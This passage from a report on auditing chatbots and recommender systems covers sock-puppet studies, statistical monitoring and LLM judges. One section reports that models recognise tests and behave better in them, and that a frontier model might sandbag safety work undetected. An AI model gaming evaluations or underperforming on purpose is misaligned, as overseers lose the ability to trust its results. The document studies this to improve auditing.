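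To learn which user features mattered, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in one respect, such as age, gender, browser or search history, and ran 120 searches from each every day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. Among the real users, too, most of Google's personalization was about location. But the artificial accounts were new, while Google and Microsoft had collected extensive data on the real users, so a month of scripted activity cannot rule out an effect of years of real use.

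The subtraction works well only when there is little noise. Suppose noise makes two results differ with probability *n*, personalization independently changes a result with probability *q*, and the two changes never cancel out. A participant's result then differs from a control's with probability 1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *q*), and the excess over the baseline is

*q*(1 − *n*)

If personalization changes 20% of results and noise changes 10%, the excess over noise is 18 points, close to the true 20%. If noise changes 95%, the excess is only 1 point. Long chatbot answers almost never repeat word for word, so an auditor who compared exact texts would miss nearly all personalization even with perfect control accounts.

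### A hundred thousand sock puppets

The largest sock puppet audit here, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), tested whether YouTube leads people toward political extremes. The researchers ran 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser had one political leaning, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos of that leaning for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each browser's YouTube home page and had the browser follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

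They judged a video's leaning by the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed *R* right-wing and *L* left-wing public figures from a fixed list, the video's slant was

(*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

which runs from −1 to +1. The first video on the home page matched the sock puppet's own leaning 58.0% of the time for the very-left group and 65.5% for the very-right group. YouTube therefore did personalize by politics, though both groups also saw some videos from the other side.

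The evidence for a slide into extremism was much weaker. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, the average slant of matching videos moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right group and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left group. Both changes were statistically significant, but with so many accounts almost any change would be. Chatbot auditors who use very large samples will need to decide in advance how big a difference must be to matter.

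Videos from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. These low averages hide an uneven spread. The 100,000 sock puppets received about 90,000 such recommendations, or 0.9 each. If these had been spread randomly, about 59% of the sock puppets would have received at least one. Only 36.1% did, and they averaged about 2.5 each. Following one such video may have made the next more likely, just as in 2025 a misrouted message to Claude made further misrouting more likely.

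Unlike people, the sock puppets always followed the recommendation. They were also not logged in, because the researchers could not create so many Google accounts. Results can also depend on the set-up. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a study that used 360 bots, each with its own account, came to the opposite conclusion. The two studies differ in more than one way, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result.

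### Separating the recommender from the user

A partisan feed may reflect the platform's choices or the user's. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the two using viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 selected users, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

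Then their paths split. One bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top "up next" recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar and the fourth picked at random from the home page. The researchers defined the user's *preference* as

partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The difference was positive for all three rules, so if people had followed only the recommendations, they would have seen less partisan material than they chose themselves. The difference was small for centrists and largest for heavy viewers of far-right videos.

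This is consistent with the finding that very-right accounts get mostly very-right recommendations. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with different histories, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with what the same person went on to watch. A feed can lean strongly to the right and still be milder than what its user chooses to watch. Whether an auditor calls such a feed harmful depends on the comparison. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief less strongly than the user's friends do.

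The real people had seen recommendations of their own when they chose those videos, so part of what the formula counts as preference may be the recommender's earlier influence.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos of the switch, however long the history was. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. One platform can thus use the same history differently in different places, and a chatbot may do the same when it has both a saved summary and a search of past chats.

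Hosseinmardi and colleagues also point out that two accounts with the same profile and history still get different recommendations, so they repeated the first experiment 2.6 times per user on average, or 1,304 bot runs in total.

### What volunteers can show

Sock puppets have invented or borrowed histories, so some researchers ask real users to share what a platform shows them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this with RegretsReporter, a browser extension for studying unwanted YouTube recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes Mozilla's 2022 study. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's own feedback buttons, chosen at random for that volunteer. The "Don't recommend channel" button was the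 most effective at preventing similar recommendations.

People who install such an extension are probably more annoyed with YouTube than most users. If 10% of all users often get recommendations they regret, and these users are five times as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up 36% of the volunteers. The problem would then look more than three times as common as it is. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

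Random assignment determined which button each volunteer's click would press, so the volunteers in each group were alike on average, and a difference between groups was probably due to the button. The comparison is sound for these volunteers even if they are unusual, but it may not hold for people who never complain.

Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's volunteers could also click YouTube's own buttons or keep watching the kind of video they had rejected, which also complicates the results. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each sock puppet watched 40 videos on one topic and then tried one way of removing that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. A different button worked best in Mozilla's study, perhaps because Mozilla measured how similar the later videos were, while Liu and colleagues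 counted videos from a fixed list of channels.

Volunteers are most useful for checking artificial tests. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared the recommendations that real users got with those from YouTube's API and from browsers with no history. Real users who searched for antivaccine content saw more provaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than either automated method returned. Yet most of the studies covered in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* did not account for personalization. Researchers make the same mistake when they use stateless tests of chatbots to describe what users see.

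### AI agents as test users

A scripted sock puppet behaves too simply to resemble most people, and auditors usually vary its behavior and its profile together. If a "conservative" account follows conservative politicians and also lists an older age, an auditor cannot tell which one the platform responded to. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, addressed both problems by having a language model operate the accounts.

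They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political attitudes, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X, the former Twitter. GPT-4o read every post in an account's feed and decided, in line with the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Twenty of the 80 accounts had a profile that matched the persona. The other three groups of 20 showed X a different age, gender or location, while the instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same. If π stands for these instructions and *Y* for a property of the feed, such as its share of toxic posts, the effect of changing the visible profile from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

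E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

where E is the average over accounts. GPT-4o may be a poor imitation of a person, but a constant bias in its behavior cancels out in this subtraction.

The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days, starting on Election Day in November 2024. Each used both the "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the "For You" feed.

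| Kind of post | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

The overall figure for toxic posts describes neither group. It hides a large increase for left-leaning personas and no clear change for right-leaning ones.

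Averaging across personas hid even more when the researchers changed the profiles. Across all personas, age, gender and location had no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Some were in opposite directions, so they canceled out in the average. Joint tests confirmed that profile changes affected all six properties measured, although it is unclear which of the 26 individual results are real. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a profile when it has little other information about a user.

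A chatbot audit could likewise find that immigrants and citizens get equally good help on average, even if immigrants get worse help with housing and better help with something else.

Agents can also help with the analysis. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that lets ordinary users test a suspicion such as "I see this ad because I am a woman". A language model writes several versions of an invented person that differ mainly in one trait, the tool collects the ads each version receives, and a model then rates which group each ad seems aimed at. Ads have no standard labels that a program could count, so this rating step is closer to what a chatbot audit needs than anything in the YouTube studies.

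### Reading the code of X

Researchers usually have to infer what an algorithm does from its outputs because they rarely get to read its code. Of the 176 algorithm audits found in one review, only one inspected source code. X published much of its recommender's code in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the roughly 615,000 lines by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to what produced it.

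Researchers found 13 dead ends in X's published code, where code that runs depends on something X did not publish. The models that score each post are missing, as are the real values of the 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or share counts. All 30 appear in the code as zero. The code shows that a paid blue checkmark is an input to the ranking model, but not whether it helps or hurts a post.

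The release also contains old code that no longer runs. In 2023, this code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts are gone or inactive in the 2025 version. An auditor who only searched the files could have reported a rule that X no longer used.

The 2025 update added Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The code shows how X treats a labeled post but not how Grok chooses the label. Bekavac and Mayer note that even an auditor who had Grok's weights and instructions might get a different label when running it again on the same post. An auditor would therefore need both the model and the labels X stores, just as a provider needs a log to replay an answer.

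A chatbot's code would explain even less than X's, because almost everything the chatbot writes depends on the model's weights, the hidden system prompt and the user's context, none of which are in the code.

### Companies that resist, and systems that change

Sandvig and colleagues predicted that audits would meet "organized and powerful corporate opposition", and some have. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observatory, which published data on political ads. Volunteers used its browser extension, Ad Observer, to share the ads they saw. Facebook said the tool broke its privacy rules. That summer the Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch also ended a volunteer study of Instagram, after what it called threats from Facebook. Facebook denied that it had planned to sue.

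Audits also face less deliberate obstacles. X temporarily locked some of the agents' accounts and asked for email verification, which interrupted their sessions. Morosini and colleagues had to automate the recovery and check that the losses did not fall more heavily on one group than another.

Platforms also change while researchers study them. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but its public code had received only two substantial updates by the time of the audit. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube made large changes to its recommendations. A company could keep the system fixed during its own experiment, and Morosini and colleagues consider company-run experiments the strongest evidence of cause and effect. But such experiments are rare, and the company decides whether to run them.

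The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights of access to information about recommender systems. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and approved researchers can request non-public data needed to study *systemic risks*, which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The article also covers publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision limits how far platforms can restrict that access.

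For some time it was unclear whether these rules applied to chatbots. The Act defines a search engine with websites in mind, but Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the definition should cover a service that writes answers instead of listing links. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, as The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports.

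The new duties include a yearly independent audit and access for approved researchers, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, so researchers cannot yet judge how useful the access will be. ChatGPT's search feature triggered the designation with about 159 million monthly users, and it is not yet clear how much researchers will learn about answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

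The limit to systemic risks also matters. A researcher could argue that refusing legal help to immigrants threatens fundamental rights. Flattering advice about a bakery would be harder to present as a systemic risk, unless the researcher already had evidence that many people were getting it.

### What carries over to chatbots

Auditors of AI models can use control accounts in almost the same way as auditors of recommender systems. An auditor can set up identical accounts, send the same question from all of them at the same time and treat differences between the answers as noise. But two accounts may be too few. If a provider is running an experiment on half of its users, two control accounts will be in the same group half the time, and the auditor will not see the effect of the experiment. With five control accounts, this happens only about 6% of the time.

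The eleven-minute wait is not enough for chatbots, because their memory can last for months. One test question may affect all the later ones unless the auditor uses temporary chats or a new account for each question.

Repeated runs are even more necessary for chatbots than for feeds because each run yields less evidence. One visit to YouTube's home page shows about eight videos, while one request to a chatbot produces one answer. An auditor needs about 200 answers from each account to tell a 10% refusal rate from a 20% one, just as when comparing two wordings of a request.

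Data donation also works for chatbots, as studies of ChatGPT's saved memories have shown, but donated chats are harder to compare. Few people ask a chatbot the same question in the same words, whereas millions may see the same video. A browser extension modeled on Hannák and colleagues' server could solve this by sending each question, with the donor's permission, to fresh control accounts at the same moment. It could also use random assignment, as Mozilla did, to switch memory off for half of the donor's questions. Comparing the halves would show how memory changes the answers to real questions from real accounts. But the control accounts would receive private questions, so many donors might leave out those about health and money, where a bad answer can do the most harm.

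Counterfactual bots are only partly suited to auditing chatbots. A bot can watch the next video in someone's history regardless of what YouTube has just recommended, but a person's next message in a chat usually responds to the last answer. If the bakery owner wrote "Thanks, then I'll sign the lease", that message would make no sense after an answer that warned her about the rent. Replayed histories therefore suit the first answer in a new chat. For longer conversations, auditors need simulated users that can react, which again raises the question of whether they behave like real people. A chatbot may also detect that it is talking to a test account.

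The biggest difference between feeds and chatbots is that feeds draw on a shared catalogue. Every video or web page has its own address, so a program can check whether two users saw the same one, and researchers can label it once and count it wherever it appears. Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets watched 15 million videos, but only about 400,000 different ones. A chatbot composes each answer, so nearly every answer is a new item that someone has to read and label.

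Auditors must therefore decide which differences in meaning count before they measure anything. Two replies to the bakery owner may have hardly a sentence in common and both warn her that the rent is too high. Two others may be almost identical except that one omits the warning. A program that measures overlapping words would rate the second pair as more similar, even though only the first pair agrees about the rent. The auditor could instead check whether each answer says that rent takes too large a share of sales. Once every answer is labeled "yes" or "no", the noise baseline works as it did for search results, because identical accounts will agree much more often on the label than on the wording.

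Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, suggest choosing such questions by breaking a broad risk into scenarios that name the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequences. For the tenant, the scenario might be that a recent immigrant asks for a letter about a deposit and the chatbot refuses or leaves out the legal demand. The suspected cause would be saved memories, and the wider consequence would be that immigrants as a group recover less of their money. From this scenario, the auditor can work out which accounts to create and what to look for in the answers.

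An audit that fixes its scenario in advance will miss any harm that nobody thought to describe. For example, an auditor who checks only whether the tenant gets a letter will not notice that his letter asks for less money than it should.

Labeling adds errors of its own, whether people or language models do it. A judge that tends to mistake imperfect English for a weak argument may rate the immigrant's letters lower even when the chatbot has treated both tenants alike. Identical control accounts will not reveal this, because the judge makes the same mistake with both. The auditor has to test the judge separately, for instance by giving it the same letter with and without small language errors.

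Chatbot auditors can often check outputs against a clearer standard than auditors of recommender systems can. There is no agreed definition of a neutral political feed, so researchers compare feeds with substitutes such as posts in chronological order. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* modeled which videos TikTok would have recommended based only on likes, views and similar figures. Many questions to a chatbot, however, have a correct answer, or at least call for a warning that any competent adviser would give. Auditors can check each response against that standard, so they can catch a fault even when every account gets it.

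## Monitoring a deployed model across its users

An outside auditor learns only about the accounts in the audit. A provider holds everyone's conversations, so it could find a fault that no volunteer or test account encounters. Since nobody can read billions of messages, providers take samples, have software grade them and track the rate of bad answers. But the rate across all users may barely change even when a small group gets much worse answers.

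### How an average hides a concentrated fault

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's conversations contain sycophancy. An update then raises the rate to 30% for one user in a thousand and changes nothing for anyone else. The new average is

0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 2% = 2.028%

The table shows how many conversations the provider must grade to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

| Comparison | Rates | Conversations needed |
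|---|---|---|
| All users, before and after the update | 2% and 2.028% | About 3.9 million from each period |
| Affected users and other users | 30% and 2% | About 26 from each group |
| The same, when the provider tests 1,000 groups | 30% and 2% | About 80 from each group |

The 26 comes from a slightly more cautious version of the earlier formula for comparing two rates, which gives 23.

Even 3.9 million conversations from each period would not be enough to show that the model had changed, because a rise of 0.028 points could have many other causes. If students come back from a holiday and ask for more feedback on their essays, sycophancy could rise by more than that with no change in the model.

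The increase among these users is hard to detect mainly because the fault also occurs in other users' conversations. Suppose the same users instead met a fault that nobody else gets, such as advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine, in 30% of their conversations. The fault would appear in 0.03% of all conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Monitoring overall rates therefore works much better for new faults than for a common fault that becomes more frequent for a few people.

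### Looking for a group nobody has named

Comparing 26 conversations from each group is enough only if the provider already knows which group to examine. If it doesn't, it could test many groups of users, divided by language, subscription or type of question. But if it tests 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level and none of them differs from other users, about 50 will still appear to differ by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. In this example, it only triples the number of conversations needed.

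Getting the right group onto the list is harder. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce over a million combinations, so a million sampled conversations would supply about one for each. Cha cites earlier work that found that checking every overlapping group can be intractable, and argues that broad categories such as race or gender can hide harm to some of their members.

A provider can find affected users without naming groups to check by counting faults for each user, since an affected user will encounter the fault repeatedly. Suppose it grades 20 conversations from each of a million users and flags anyone with at least five sycophantic ones. It would flag about 760 of the 1,000 affected users and about 40 of the others. Staff could then look for something the flagged users share, perhaps a certain kind of saved memory.

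Real users would be harder to separate, because people who often ask for opinions probably get more sycophancy anyway. The method also misses people who rarely use the chatbot, and it requires the provider to keep each grade linked to an account, which creates a privacy problem.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Anthropic's best-documented tool for looking across users is Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

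1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then sorts them into clusters.
3. The software discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a further check removes summaries that contain private information.
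5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map or in a hierarchy of topics.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, processing the 7.8 million conversations in the example would cost less than $4,000, though careful grading would cost more.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, which only a few staff may see. In one cluster, many accounts had requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged harmless Dungeons & Dragons statistics and often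 missed translations of sexual content.

Most of these successes concern what users do with the model. If Clio groups conversations by task, honest and flattering reviews of business plans end up in the same cluster. An analyst can instead study the model's behavior, for example by comparing refusal rates between clusters, but a fault concentrated in one group of users would still be hard to see. At the rates in the example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 5,000 sycophantic ones from ordinary users and 75 from the affected group.

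Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors and cannot prove that a behavior is absent. To protect privacy, it also does not support analysis by geography, so a fault confined to one country could go unnoticed.

### Changing only the user's name

A provider that suspects a particular kind of unfairness can test for it directly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested for stereotyping based on users' first names, which ChatGPT then had in about 15% of chats. They took the opening messages of real conversations, generated answers to each under different user names, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The tests covered six models and 1.1 million distinct messages.

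Some differences arise by chance. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks a meaning at random, it will sometimes give a woman the teaching projects and a man the engineering ones. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs with the opposite pattern. If women get the teaching projects with probability *a* and men with probability *b*, the net rate is

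*a*(1 − *b*) − *b*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *b*

If both probabilities are 50%, each pattern occurs in 25% of pairs and the net rate is zero. If they are 70% and 50%, the patterns occur in 35% and 15% of pairs, and the net rate is 20%. The reversed pairs act as a noise baseline, so the test needs no separate control accounts.

Across random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but it exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The overall average hid this problem because it was concentrated in one kind of task. Rates were also about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, so an auditor who tested only custom instructions would have underestimated the problem. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups.

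The method misses the effects of anything a name does not convey, such as the immigrant tenant's imperfect English, which would stay the same if the researchers changed his name. They also tested only opening messages in English, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The method would also miss a fault that depends on one person's combination of saved memories. But a provider could change other parts of the profile in the same way, without knowing the user's race or gender.

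### Testing a new version before everyone gets it

In a *staged rollout*, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users, compares their conversations with everyone else's, and expands the release if nothing looks wrong. If the provider chooses these users at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the new version. But a first stage with 10,000 users would include only about ten from the affected group in the example. The comparison also depends on what the provider measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test because users seemed to like it. Faults that develop as a chatbot's memory fills up may not appear until after the rollout ends.

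OpenAI has also tested models on real conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next answer, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The team used the share of bad answers to predict how often the model would misbehave after release.

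The forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Estimates from a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before were correct in 7. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

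Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The method is therefore most useful for large changes. Even a twofold error would hide a rise from 2% to 2.028%.

The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with sensitive problems may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat or opt out, so the forecasts could miss faults that mainly affect them.

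### Searching for rare behavior on purpose

A developer can try to provoke a rare fault instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) builds on BLOOM, an existing tool that starts from a short description of a behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. A language model invents situations in which the behavior might occur, plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and scores the result from 0 to 10.

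BLOOM-WILT improves the search in two ways. The simulated user changes its approach after seeing which earlier conversations scored highest. The software also makes the tested model's relevant answers more likely. For each token, it runs the model once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behavior, then combines the two probabilities:

log *p*(normal) + β log *p*(instructed)

The setting β controls the strength of the push, and at zero the model writes as usual. Suppose a model reviewing the bakery plan would normally write "risky" 95% of the time and "sound" 5%. With an instruction to flatter, it would write "risky" 10% of the time and "sound" 90%. If β is 1, the software multiplies the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Sound" then comes up 32% of the time, about six times as often as normal. The software also excludes words that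 the model would almost never write normally.

Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviors on four small open models. BLOOM-WILT got higher scores than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. With the same amount of computation, the average score for Qwen3.5 4B encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100%.

These percentages are the judge's scores, not the share of ordinary conversations in which the model encourages self-harm. The search finds realistic examples that developers can study and train against, but it does not measure how many users would encounter them. Someone must first specify the behavior to search for and, if it depends on the user, probably describe the kind of user who triggers it. The method also requires the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for closed products.

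### Judges with the same blind spots

All of these methods rely on language models to grade text, because there is too much of it for people to read. Eloundou and colleagues found that their judge's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. In an early version, they included in the judge's input which answer had gone to which group, and it rated nearly every difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

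The wording of the question can also make a judge find too many faults. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticize every conversation, it will find something wrong with each, however small. Anthropic advises them to let Claude give an answer such as "nothing notable".

Missed faults are a greater danger when only a few users are affected. If a judge catches half of all sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the number of conversations needed from each group in the example rises from 26 to about 65, which is still manageable. But if the judge catches only a tenth of the sycophantic answers that go to affected users, the number rises to about 1,460. This could easily happen with tailored sycophancy, because a judge may rate praise for the bakery plan as sincere if it isn't shown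 the saved memory behind the praise or the warning a stranger would get.

A judge may also fail to mark down habits that it shares with the model it grades. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade answers from 15 models made by four companies, and they warn that it may have favored OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. More reassuringly, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, for the 11 models that both had tested.

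Two companies' tools may share a blind spot even when they agree, since people generally like flattery and developers everywhere train models partly on human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues also tried judges from other companies and found no substantial improvement overall. However, Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 with human raters on the Hispanic–White comparisons, twice that of GPT-4o. A second judge from another company therefore seems worthwhile, and it would be useful for people to read the conversations on which the two judges disagree.

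### Models that recognize a test

An audit with invented users is informative only if the model treats them like real ones. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, but recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. An auditor who runs 100 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no misbehavior. The auditor would then use the rule of three to put the rate below 3%, when it is 5% in real conversations.

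System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now discuss this problem. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists the model's awareness of tests among the limitations of its alignment results. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, the first author of the deployment simulation paper, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety work it disliked. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's extensive tests suggest Astra is better aligned than earlier models. The concerns about test awareness and sandbagging make good results from test accounts less convincing, though they don't establish that Astra treats those accounts differently from customers.

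Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested. In the deployment simulations by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. A provider can avoid the problem by monitoring actual use. According to its system card, OpenAI checks all outside use of Astra that involves tools for signs of misaligned behavior. Inside the company, it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning.

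This monitoring has gaps too. The coverage that the card describes for customers does not include a chat about a bakery if the model uses no tools. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who should look

A provider that finds a fault may have to delay a release or admit that customers got bad advice, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly. Outsiders do not have this conflict of interest, but they have far less evidence. Wang, Baumann and colleagues published a tool that anyone can use to monitor chat products continuously. In their own study, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits. At that pace, collecting 3.9 million answers would take about nine years, and all of them would come from test accounts without real histories.

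Public conversations can partly replace the provider's logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran the deployment simulation on about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. For three GPT-5 models, the estimates were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times as large for faults linked to tools and longer tasks. The estimates also cannot cover faults that depend on ChatGPT's memory, because WildChat lacks it.

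Better evidence requires access to the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Auditors could examine model internals, training processes and internal records, and interview staff. The paper defines four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

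The paper also proposes that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after incidents or major releases. This suits chatbots, whose behavior can change within weeks. But auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them, so the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, research into other ways to pay auditors, and a body to oversee them. Several of its authors work for organizations that test AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. The audits would find a fault concentrated in certain groups of users only if the auditors asked for results on those groups.

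Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a narrower form of access, a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio and gave the teams only the grouped results. It could review their work for privacy, confidential information, potential for misuse and accuracy, but the teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, most often when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A tenant or bakery owner who gets bad advice is therefore using the model in a common and important way.

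The teams' independence was limited. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. It removed or edited results that covered less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mostly because those results described ways around its safeguards. The researchers could not read the conversations to check Claude's labels. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

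Samples of this size are also too small to reliably detect the concentrated fault in the example. With 250,000 conversations before and after an update, a team could reliably detect a rise from 2% to about 2.11%, which is four times the rise the fault causes. Counting faults for each user would work better, but the teams got only grouped results.

### Duties to report incidents

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the authorities.

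These duties cover few of the faults discussed here. California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control over a model that leads to injury or death. The European definition is broader and includes serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory refusals are more likely to qualify than flattery, as with systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. A company can report only what it has noticed, so a duty to report does little about a fault that doesn't show up in the company's averages.

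### The privacy objection

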